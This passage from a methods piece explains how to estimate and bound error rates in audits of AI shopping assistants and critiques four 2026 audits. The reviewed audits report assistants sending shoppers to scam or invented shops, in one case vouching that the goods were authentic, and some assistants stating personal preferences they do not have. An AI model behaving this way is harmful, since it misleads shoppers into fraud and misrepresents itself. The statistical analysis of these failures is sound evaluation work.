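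Let *f* be the judge's score for a response and *Y* the experts' score, each 1 for an omitted drawback and 0 otherwise. With *N* unreviewed responses and *n* reviewed ones, the corrected rate is

corrected rate = (average of *f* over the *N* unreviewed) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* reviewed).

The second average is the judge's typical error. If the judge marks too many omissions among the reviewed responses, the formula lowers the rate for all of them. The 95% margin of error is

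1.96 × √(σ²_error/*n* + σ²_judge/*N*),

where σ²_error is the variance of *f* − *Y* and σ²_judge is the variance of *f*. Because *N* is large, the margin depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary.

In an invented example, experts score 300 randomly chosen responses from one assistant's 7,200.

| | Experts: omitted | Experts: mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: omitted | 66 | 24 | 90 |
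| Judge: mentioned | 9 | 201 | 210 |
| Total | 75 | 225 | 300 |

The judge flags omissions in 30% of these responses and the experts in 25%, so the judge's rate is 5 points too high. If its rate for the other 6,900 responses is 32%, the corrected rate is 27%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several other methods that use the same data. The Rogan–Gladen method, which comes from medical testing, estimates how often the judge flags a real omission (*q*₁, here 66/75, or 88%) and how often it correctly clears a response without one (*q*₀, here 201/225, or 89.3%). The corrected rate is (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), where *p* is the judge's rate. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gives the judge's scores a weight that falls towards zero if the judge is poor. The best weight in this example is 0.66.

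| Method | Estimated rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | 32.0% | 1.1 points, ignoring bias |
| Experts' 300 labels alone | 25.0% | 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 27.6% | 4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 27.0% | 3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 26.3% | 3.4 points |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin but is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight matches their most efficient estimator.

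PPI++ makes the 300 labels worth about 614. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the multiplier as

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*_total)),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', and *N*_total counts all the responses. Here ρ² is 0.53, so the multiplier is 2.05. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use below 0.2. The software that accompanies the paper refuses to calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels, and that is a bare minimum.

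Arawjo's simulations show why the judge's scores in this example shouldn't be used directly, even though many researchers would accept its kappa of 0.73 with the experts as good enough. For scores on a five-point scale, statistical tests on uncorrected scores were most likely to find a difference that didn't exist when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. For yes-or-no scores, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

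Such false findings can occur when the judge's error differs between assistants. If the judge overstates omissions by 5 points for an assistant that writes short answers and makes no net error for one that writes long answers, the two will appear 5 points apart even when they are equally good. With 7,200 responses each, the ordinary margin of error for the difference is about 1.5 points, so the gap would look conclusive. The auditor should therefore estimate the judge's error separately for each assistant, which takes 1,200 labels for four assistants at 300 each.

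An auditor may not need a correction formula. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested a simpler procedure on four sets of responses that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each estimate with the true average. They sorted responses into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels for the sample. In their main tests, which used labels for a quarter of the responses, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the scores.

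Even two groups can be enough to match PPI++. In the example above, sampling separately from the responses the judge marked as omissions and from the rest would give the same margin of 3.4 points.

Liu and colleagues found that more elaborate designs could backfire. Collecting more labels in groups where the judge's confidence seemed low helped in some cases, but it increased the error where confidence was high even though people disagreed. Using a first batch of labels to decide where to collect the rest improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume the sampling plan doesn't depend on the labels already collected, although newer versions relax this. An auditor without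 a statistician should fix the plan in advance.

All these methods also work only if the reviewed responses resemble the unreviewed ones. If experts had scored only flagged responses and found the judge's rate 20 points too high, the formula would cut the overall rate from 32% to 12%. That would be badly wrong if the judge scored ordinary responses accurately.

The correction also does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of templates. In the running example, that uncertainty and the smaller sampling terms came to 5.9 points. Independent errors add as squares, so including the error in the judge's correction gives prediction-powered inference a margin of about 7 points. More expert labels would reduce only the error in the judge's correction.

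### From defective items to the headline rate

Reviewers who check only a sample of an audit's items can estimate roughly how many are defective but can't identify them all, so some may stay in the audit. These items can change the headline rate only up to a definite limit.

Let *r* be the headline rate and *d* the share of responses that come from defective items. If *v* is the rate among valid items and *e* the unknown rate among defective ones, then

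*r* = (1 − *d*)*v* + *d* × *e*.

The value of *e* must lie between 0 and 1. Solving for *v* at those two extremes shows that the rate among valid items lies between

(*r* − *d*)/(1 − *d*) and *r*/(1 − *d*),

cut off at 0 and 1. With *r* = 30% and *d* = 2%, the limits are 28.6% and 30.6%. A clean random sample of 150 items would therefore be enough to show that defects hardly affect this headline rate.

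Horowitz and Manski published bounds of this kind in 1995. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) restates their setting, in which a researcher knows only an upper limit on the share of contaminated data. The auditor likewise knows only an upper limit on *d*, and should use that limit because the interval widens as *d* grows.

Knowing how the defects arise can narrow the interval. In the earlier example, a tenth of the products had outdated facts and the measured rate was 37%, so the true rate is between 30% and 41%. Nearly every response about those products counted as an omission, so *e* is close to 1 and the true rate is close to 30%.

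The formula gives the rate among valid items only. Sometimes the auditor instead wants the rate all items would have shown without errors, for example when the prompts are sound but the judge has scored some responses wrongly. If up to 2% of the scores are wrong, the correct rate can be from 28% to 32%.

Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, show how far apart the two calculations can be. They take a survey in which 7.3% of older men reported difficulty with bathing, and assume that up to 15% of the answers are wrong. The true share could then be as high as 22.3%. If the errors are unrelated to a man's actual condition, the rate among correct answers also holds for everyone, and the maximum is 7.3/0.85, or 8.6%. An auditor can apply the narrower limits to the whole set of items only by making a similar assumption, that assistants would omit drawbacks equally often for products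 with valid items and products with defective ones.

Missing responses make a comparison between two assistants more uncertain than either assistant's own rate, because the uncertainties in the two rates add up. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) gives the limits for a trial in which some outcomes are unusable, and the same limits apply to comparing two assistants. Suppose one assistant omits drawbacks in 30% of its usable responses and the other in 24%, and 5% of each assistant's responses are unusable. The difference over all responses is then between 0.7 and 10.7 points, so the first assistant omits drawbacks more often whatever the unusable responses contain. If 8% were unusable, the limits would be −2.5 and 13.5 points, and either assistant could be worse.

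### The limits for uncovered use

Uncovered use has a similar formula. Suppose the audit's rate *r* is exactly right for covered use, and a share *u* of real requests is uncovered. The failure rate in those requests could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true overall rate lies between

(1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*.

With *r* = 30% and *u* = 30%, the limits are 21% and 51%. In the running example, 35% of requests were uncovered and the weighted rate for the rest was 22.3%, so the limits are 14.5% and 49.5%.

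Manski and Molinari derive this interval for surveys in which some people don't answer a question, and its width equals the missing share. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes an early application by Manski, who asked what share of homeless people have a home six months later when researchers can find only some of them again. If they find 80% and half of those have homes, the share for the whole group is between 40% and 60%, however many people the study began with.

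The table compares the effect of defective items and uncovered use on a headline rate of 30%.

| Share affected | Limits if that share of responses is defective | Limits if that share of real requests is uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28.6–30.6% | 29.4–31.4% |
| 10% | 22.2–33.3% | 27.0–37.0% |
| 20% | 12.5–37.5% | 24.0–44.0% |
| 30% | 0–42.9% | 21.0–51.0% |

For the same share, defects give an interval at least as wide as uncovered use does. Uncovered use is usually the greater problem, because its share is likely to be larger and reviewing the audit's own items can't reduce it. If experts read all 2,400 items in the running example and found every one valid, *d* would fall to zero. The limits of 14.5% and 49.5% still wouldn't change, because the items contain no evidence about reassurance or problems after purchase. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* makes the general point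 that a larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't help with missing information of this kind, which requires better data.

An auditor can narrow the interval by assuming something about the uncovered requests. If their failure rate were between 10% and 50%, the interval for *r* = 30% and *u* = 30% would run from 24% to 36%. These narrower limits hold only if the assumption is true, so the auditor should state it and publish the wider limits too.

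### Estimating the uncovered share from real requests

To measure *u*, the auditor needs a random sample of real requests. Reviewers compare each request with the audit's list of request types and record whether any of them match. If 60 of 200 requests have no match, the estimate of *u* is 30%, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 24% to 37%. If *u* is 37%, the upper end of that interval, the true rate lies between 19% and 56%.

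The 60 unmatched requests are also the data that the audit lacked. The auditor can send them to the assistant and have experts score the answers. If the assistant omits a drawback in 24 of the 60, or 40%, the estimated overall rate is

0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% = 33%.

If the 30% for covered use is exact, the margin of error is about 4 points. Sixty real requests have narrowed the interval from 30 points wide to about 8, while thousands more templated items would have left it at 30.

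The result depends on how reviewers define a match. "Good headphones for plane under 100" matches the audit if any request for a recommendation counts as covered, but not if the matching audit item must also include a budget and a purpose. A loose definition makes *u* small, but it also makes it harder to defend the assumption that *r* is right for covered use. The auditor should write down the definition before reading the requests, and should also check *r* using real requests of the covered kinds.

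The requests must also be a random sample of what people ask the assistant under test during the audit period. The auditor shouldn't remove duplicates. If one person sent 20 of the 200 requests, those 20 aren't independent observations, and the interval of 24% to 37% is too narrow. Drawing one request per user would avoid this but would underrepresent heavy users unless the auditor weighted each request by the number its user had sent.

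The most demanding assumption is that the auditor has access to representative logs. Customer-service messages and public chat logs are too skewed. The company behind the assistant has suitable logs, and it could let an auditor classify 200 randomly drawn requests on its premises. Without that access, *u* could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the limits on the overall rate would be too wide to use.

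Even a company's logs may be incomplete, for example if they exclude users who refused to have their conversations stored. The auditor can apply the same limits to the missing requests. If the logs omit 20% of requests and 30% of the rest are uncovered, *u* is between 24% and 44%. If *u* is 44% and the audit's headline rate is 30%, the auditor can conclude only that the rate in real use is between 17% and 61%.

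## How well do published audits of shopping advice support their headline numbers?

Calculating those limits requires a random sample of reviewed responses and a sample of real requests, and published audits of shopping advice rarely have both. Readers can still judge a headline rate from the audit's design: who wrote the prompts, how many wordings they used, which products and version of the assistant the auditor tested, who checked the scores, and which responses the percentage is calculated from.

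One documented case is enough to prove that an assistant sometimes sends shoppers to a fake shop. An audit can show that one assistant does this more often than another only if the gap between them is larger than the likely error. It can estimate how often this happens in real use only if its prompts represent what people ask.

Four audits from 2026 make these kinds of claims. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, from universities in Maastricht, Utrecht and Zurich, tested consumer websites and APIs. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 37,000 responses to see which brands assistants find and recommend. The companies Podqi and Product.ai each ran tests that news sites reported in the autumn.

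| Audit | Prompts | Products | Assistants | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | 117 questions from public chat logs | Any physical goods | ChatGPT and Gemini (website and API), Google's AI Overviews | ChatGPT states a personal preference in 79% of recommending responses |
| Jack and colleagues | 215 prompts in 19 sectors | 533 brands | GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through APIs | About half of small brands never appear |
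| Podqi | A few fixed questions | 151 brands | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity | Risky sites in about 9% of responses |
| Product.ai | 220 questions | Laptops, mattresses, sunscreen and others | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity | Factual conflicts on 86% of questions |

### Real questions on consumer websites

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A small language model flagged 3,432 messages as possible requests for commercial advice. The team used 593 of them to refine its definitions and labelled the other 2,839 by hand, confirming 2,528. The team had told the model to skip doubtful cases and did not check the messages it skipped. The collection therefore shows how people word such requests but not how often they make them.

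The inclusion rules limit coverage by leaving out comparisons of named products, such as an iPhone against a Pixel, and questions about something the user already owns. In the running example, comparisons and problems after purchase made up 40% of real requests. For the audit, the team kept only requests for physical products and dropped those that were very specific or mentioned a place. Two people then checked 150 of the remaining questions and accepted 117. The accepted questions have a median length of eight words and keep their original spelling.

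The 79% is a share of only the responses that recommended something. Across the three consumer-facing systems, 700 of 836 responses did. The paper's introduction omits this restriction and gives the figure as 79% "of responses". If ChatGPT recommended something as often as the three systems did overall, the share of all its responses would be about 66%.

The 2% for AI Overviews comes from an even smaller sample. The team recovered overviews for only 134 of 351 Google searches, so 2% is at most three responses.

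ChatGPT also called a product "the best" in 73% of its responses that recommended a product, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. It asked the user a clarifying question in 82% of these responses, compared with 94% for Gemini and 97% for AI Overviews.

Each of the 117 questions is a different wording, so this audit has almost ten times as many wordings as the running example. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling questions, which takes differences between wordings into account. Their figures on repeated requests allow a rough check. ChatGPT's three responses to the same question disagreed about using the first person on 21% of questions. If every response had an independent 79% chance of using it, they would disagree on

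1 − 0.79³ − 0.21³ = 50%

of questions. ChatGPT's choice of voice therefore depends heavily on the question, and asking the same question three times gives much less information than asking three questions. With roughly 290 recommending responses, the margin of error on the 79% is about 7 points instead of the 5 that independent responses would give. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is 72 points.

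Errors by the LLM judge can't explain that gap either. People labelled 56 responses that made recommendations, without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's agreement with them on first-person preferences was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Fifty-six responses from three systems are too few to correct each system's rate separately. But the judge would have had to mislabel most responses to create a difference of 72 points, and its agreement with people would then have been far below 0.78.

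The smaller differences are less well supported. Agreement on clarifying questions was 0.64, and the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is only 12 points, so much of it could come from the judge missing some of ChatGPT's questions. The researchers left two other features out of their results. One was whether the response was an unranked list, on which agreement was only 0.08.

### How much answers change when the question is repeated

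The products themselves changed far more between repeats than the way the assistant presented them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard overlap, the number of products that two responses share divided by the number of different products in both together:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one response recommends headphones from Sony, Bose and Apple, and another recommends Sony, Sennheiser and JBL, they share one of the five brands named, an overlap of 0.2.

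When the same question was asked twice, the average overlap between the two sets of recommendations was 0.421 for AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT's two sets of recommendations differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. An auditor who asked each system only once could therefore easily mistake random variation for a consistent difference between the systems.

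Whether a response recommended anything at all changed between repeats for only 11% to 13% of questions, while whether it labelled a product as the best changed for 27% to 40%. A claim such as "ChatGPT recommends this phone" therefore needs many more repeats than a claim about how often ChatGPT recommends something. Averages over many questions are also more stable. In ChoiceEval, for example, the brand rankings hardly changed between runs.

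Jack and colleagues cite higher overlaps, between 0.50 and 0.61, for the brands recommended when the same prompt ran 30 times in a day. Two different Samsung phones would therefore count as a match. They also used APIs, which let the auditor fix the model and its settings.

The audit reports an overlap of only 0.263 in four-turn conversations, compared with 0.50 to 0.61 for its brand recommendations, and attributes the drop to the simulated buyer, whose follow-up questions took each conversation in a different direction. That is probably part of the explanation, since the overlap fell from 0.387 in the first turn to 0.093 in the fourth. But some of the gap comes from a change of measure, because the conversation figures compare the websites retrieved rather than the brands recommended. The overlap was already well below 0.50 in the first turn, before the buyer had any chance to react.

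### Why an API test can miss what consumers see

Most audits use APIs because scripts can send thousands of requests through them and specify the exact model. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared the sources that each company's website and API cited, they typically sent the API request 0.17 seconds after capturing the website's response. The sources overlapped by only 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini, but these figures need a baseline because even two identical requests to the same website often bring up different sources.

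| Average overlap of cited domains | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer website, asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Consumer website against API | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Moving from the website to the API roughly halves an overlap that was already low. Changes in search results over time can't explain this, because the repeats were hours apart while the paired requests were almost simultaneous. Still, a reader who compares 12% with 100% will greatly overestimate the difference between the website and the API.

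The differences also follow a pattern, so repeating the prompts more times wouldn't remove them. Gemini's API was 44.4 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube and 29.1 points more likely to cite Reddit. ChatGPT's API cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often, while its website cited more technology publications, such as TechRadar. A regulator who used the API would therefore overestimate how much ChatGPT's website relies on manufacturers' own pages.

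The study can't determine the cause because the companies don't fully document how either version works. The website may use a different model, search system or set of background instructions. ChatGPT's website doesn't show logged-out visitors which model they are using. When the researchers asked, it named GPT-5.6 luna, the model they used through the API, but they couldn't verify the answer. Gemini's website displayed its default model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the researchers used the same one through the API. Gemini's overlap was still almost as low as ChatGPT's, so a mismatched model probably isn't the whole explanation.

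An auditor also has to decide which list of sources to record. ChatGPT's API returned an average of 37 pages per search, but the response cited only about three of them. The website shows only the cited pages. The full list shows what the assistant's search found and the citations show what a reader could click on, but an auditor can't tell from either list which pages influenced the recommendation.

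These comparisons between website and API cover only sources. The researchers analysed recommended products and first-person preferences only on the consumer-facing systems, so their results don't show whether the API would recommend different products or use a different tone. Their conclusion that auditors can't assume API responses represent what consumers see is fair, but their evidence doesn't show that every API audit gives wrong recommendations.

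The audit supports the conclusion that, in early September 2026, ChatGPT expressed personal preferences far more often than Gemini or AI Overviews when answering general, mostly English questions about physical products. The requests came from the Netherlands and, for the two chatbots, from logged-out sessions with no history. A customer with an account and a long chat history might get different responses. The questions also came from public chat logs of technically minded users, so the 79% doesn't measure the rate in everyday use, even though real users wrote every prompt.

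### A 37,000-response audit of brand visibility

Jack and colleagues asked which brands have any chance of being recommended. All four authors work for a company called Unusual, and much of the paper is advice on marketing to AI assistants. Anyone who offers such advice benefits from the idea that many brands are invisible, so the way the paper measures visibility deserves a close check.

The researchers catalogued 533 brands in five tiers, from category leaders to regional firms, using sources such as analyst rankings and company registers. They sent 215 prompts about 19 sectors to GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with web search and at both low and high reasoning effort. For every catalogued brand in the prompt's sector, they recorded whether it appeared in the search results, whether the response mentioned it, and whether the response recommended it.

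| Tier | Examples | Found for a given prompt in its sector | Found at least once | Recommended when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, Datadog | 77% | 100% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | Trello, Gusto | 60% | 100% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 88% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 52% | 25–36% |
| Regional | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 48% | 13–26% |

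The first column of percentages is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, and the last gives the range over the four configurations.

The abstract reports that 48% to 52% of specialist and regional brands never appeared in any of the 37,000 runs. Each brand could have appeared in only a fraction of those runs, because a payroll company, for example, can only come up in response to prompts about payroll software or something close to it. If the 215 prompts were spread evenly over the 19 sectors, each sector had about 11 prompts and under 2,000 runs. The claim therefore means that about half of these brands failed to appear for about 11 prompts, however often the researchers repeated them.

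The kind of prompts in an audit matters as much as how many there are. Regional brands appeared much more often when the prompt mentioned their home region. A bookkeeper in Lyon would probably say where the business is or write in French. If the audit had included more such prompts, fewer regional brands would have counted as invisible. The researchers chose the 19 sectors so they could combine results across different markets, not to match what buyers ask.

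On the other hand, the share of specialist brands that never appeared would probably be higher than 48% with the assistants' own search tools alone. The figures in the "found at least once" column include runs with Exa and Brave, two outside search services that the researchers connected to the models. In the experiment that compared search tools, 60% of the specialist brands that surfaced did so only through Exa or Brave.

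The paper also changes what it means by "surface rate". The rate for category leaders is 77% in the table above, but about 4% for the same brands in a later table. The later table covers only the text of the final responses, and apparently counts every leader against every prompt, including prompts about other sectors. With 19 sectors, 77% of the prompts in one sector is about 4% of all prompts.

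Famous brands have low recommendation rates, 25% to 41%, because the assistants recommend fewer than half of the brands they mention. On a subset of 50 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort mentioned an average of 13.5 brands per response and recommended 4.8 of them, so an average mentioned brand had a 35% chance of being recommended. GPT-5.4 mini recommended 3.3 out of 7.7, or 43%. Jack and colleagues interpret the low rates as a sign that leaders need to set themselves apart from their rivals, but with lists this selective, most leaders would miss out whatever their marketing is like.

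The scoring lowers these rates further. Two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, labeled each response, and a recommendation counted only if both identified it. On average, the judges agreed on about two thirds of the brands that at least one of them listed. Counting every brand that either judge listed would have raised the number of recommendations by about half. Requiring agreement is cautious, but it doesn't remove errors that both judges make.

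The published margins are much too small for claims about buyers in general. GPT-5.4 mini at low effort recommended leaders in 29.4% of the cases where they appeared, with a 95% interval from 28.9% to 29.9%. The interval is calculated as if each combination of run and brand were an independent observation. If the rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of 215 prompts alone would produce a margin of 1.3 points, more than twice the published one. Jack and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and later in the paper they resample whole prompts and get noticeably wider intervals.

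In that later part, they also tested newer and larger models on the 50 prompts. GPT-5.5 mentioned 16.4 different brands per response, more than twice as many as GPT-5.4 mini. A rate measured on a small model could therefore be quite inaccurate for customers who use a larger one. The steep drop from famous to obscure brands appeared in every model.

None of this explains why a brand drops out. The researchers call a brand's absence from the search results a discoverability problem and its absence from the response a problem of "compellingness", but they note that the response may have run out of room or the brand may not suit the buyer. Identifying the cause would take an experiment, such as publishing new articles about some small brands and comparing those brands with others left alone. Buecheler and colleagues' experiment with sales claims could identify a cause this way, although its questions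 didn't represent real shoppers either.

The audit is convincing as a comparison between tiers. Leaders appeared for 77% of prompts in their sector and specialists for 8%, a gap far too large to be explained by the wording of the 215 prompts. The result also held to within two points when the researchers used only the roughly 320 brands whose tiers people had assigned by hand. But the audit doesn't support the claim that half of small brands are invisible to their own customers.

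### Podqi's test for scam sites

In September 2026, Podqi, which sells brands protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It collected 6,795 responses in two rounds (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's responses, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

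Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, gives examples of the questions, such as "Does [brand] ship internationally?" and "What are the top websites for buying [brand]?" These are strict templates, in which only the brand name changes. The total of 6,795 is exactly 151 brands × 3 assistants × 15, so if Podqi treated every brand the same way, each assistant gave 15 answers about each brand. In that case Podqi used at most 15 wordings, and fewer if it repeated any.

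All the reported examples ask where to buy a brand the shopper has already chosen. The test's 9% average is a share of responses to questions about finding a shop. It does not represent shopping advice in general, because many shoppers ask what to buy and the test provides no evidence about those requests.

A risky site could be a shop impersonating a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits, or an abandoned domain. Shoppers can't lose money on an abandoned domain today, though a fraudster could buy it later. Including these domains makes the rate higher than it would be if only active scams were counted. Podqi's customers are brand owners, so the company has an interest in a broad definition.

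Podqi also counted responses that mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. Of the responses containing one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned the user. Applied to the overall rate, this gives

| | Share of responses with a risky site | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the site | 57% | 5.1% |
| Showed it without comment | 34% | 3.1% |
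| Warned against it | 9% | 0.8% |

The headline on Landymore's article is about chatbots recommending scam websites, and the rate for that is about 5%, not 9%. The corrected rate would still be alarming if it applied to ordinary shopping.

Excluding responses that warned the user about a risky site changes the comparison between assistants only slightly. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its responses that contained a risky site, far more often than the other two, so its rate of such responses falls from 8% to about 6%. Gemini and Perplexity gave so few warnings that their rates barely change, and the order of the three stays the same.

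The ranking of the assistants also seems too clear to be due to the choice of brands. Each assistant gave 2,265 responses, but the 15 responses about each brand resemble each other, since a brand with many imitators will cause trouble repeatedly. Even if two responses about the same brand have a correlation of 0.3, the 4-point difference between ChatGPT and Gemini has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the 7-point difference between Perplexity and ChatGPT has a margin of about 4 points. These margins don't include the effect of question wording, which could be large with so few questions.

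The headline rate depends on the mix of questions. Antipov reports that 16% of responses to questions about international shipping and regional websites included risky sites. In some cases the assistant invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. If a third of the questions were of this type, the rate for the rest was about 5.5%, and changing only the share of regional questions could have moved the headline rate anywhere between 5.5% and 16%. Nobody can reweight the results to match real use without knowing how often shoppers ask about regional sites.

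The choice of brands has a similar effect. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. If most real questions concern well-known brands, a test that gives all 151 brands equal weight will overstate how often shoppers encounter risky links.

The share of responses with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The companies may have improved their systems, or the second round may have had relatively more of the easier questions. The rounds can't have been the same size, because 15 responses per brand don't divide equally between two rounds, and the overall rate of 9% suggests that around 60% of the responses came from the second. To rule out the second explanation, Podqi would have to compare only questions that it asked in both rounds.

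Press reports disagree on the overall figure. Geekweek Interia's *AI poleca fałszywe sklepy. Klienci nie wiedzą, że są oszukiwani* attributes to Podqi a rate of over 18% for responses to questions about buying particular brands. That figure can't be an average of 15%, 8% and 4%. It may come from a subset of the questions or a different definition, but readers of that article would think the problem is twice as common as readers of Antipov's would.

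Podqi's test is strong evidence that an assistant can describe an unrelated site as a brand's official shop. Perplexity did this for the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic. The test also reasonably supports the ranking of the three assistants on questions about where to buy a brand, at least in September 2026. It can't show how often such errors happen in real use, and Antipov points out that it also doesn't show how many people followed the links or lost money.

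### Product.ai's 86%

Product.ai is a startup that checks product claims against evidence, so it benefits if shoppers distrust AI assistants. Its study covered free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant the same 220 shopping questions five times. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), 86% of the questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict", with the assistants disagreeing on things such as prices and specifications.

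The 86% is the share of questions with a conflict, about 189 of the 220, not the share of responses that were wrong. If three assistants give the correct weight of a laptop and the fourth gives a wrong one, the question has a conflict, but three quarters of the responses are right. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, nevertheless reported that the assistants got shopping questions wrong 86% of the time.

The share of questions with a conflict also rises with the number of assistants and the number of facts compared. Suppose each stated fact has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, and any error creates a conflict. With *m* assistants each stating *f* facts, the share of questions with a conflict is

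1 − (1 − *e*)^(*mf*).

The table shows the error rate that would produce conflicts on 86% of questions. The eight-version case assumes one free and one paid version of each assistant.

| Versions compared | Facts per response | Error rate per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 39% |
| 8 | 1 | 22% |
| 8 | 10 | 2.4% |

A conflict rate of 86% could therefore come from assistants that get 39% of facts wrong or from assistants that get just over 2% wrong. These figures are only illustrations, because real errors aren't independent and requiring conflicts to be repeatable presumably excludes some random slips. Still, readers can't infer much about accuracy from the conflict rate unless they also know how many facts were compared.

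Some conflicts may involve no error. Two assistants can quote different prices for the same television because they took their prices from different shops, or because one shop changed its price between requests. Specifications can differ between countries or versions sold under the same name. Repeating a question five times would not remove such conflicts if each assistant kept using the same source. An expert would have to check each disputed fact and decide which assistant, if any, was wrong.

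The 86% also excludes errors that all the assistants share. If every assistant repeats an outdated battery life from the manufacturer's website, their answers don't conflict, so the error isn't counted. The figure could therefore include harmless disagreements and omit errors that mislead users of every assistant.

The 86% may also depend on the choice of products. The questions covered goods such as laptops, televisions and robot vacuum cleaners, which have many specifications and frequent price changes. Requests for a good novel or a gift would give the assistants fewer facts to disagree about. If the 220 questions were a random sample of shopping requests, the margin of error on the 86% would be about 5 points, but they were invented, so that margin does not apply to real use.

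Product.ai's result supports the claim that leading assistants can persistently contradict one another about the same product, which is useful to know before relying on a single answer. The combined figure can't be used to rank the assistants, because a conflict involves at least two of them and doesn't show which is wrong. Product.ai would have to publish the share of checked facts that each assistant got wrong to support a ranking, and it would also need to sample questions from those shoppers ask to estimate a rate in real use.
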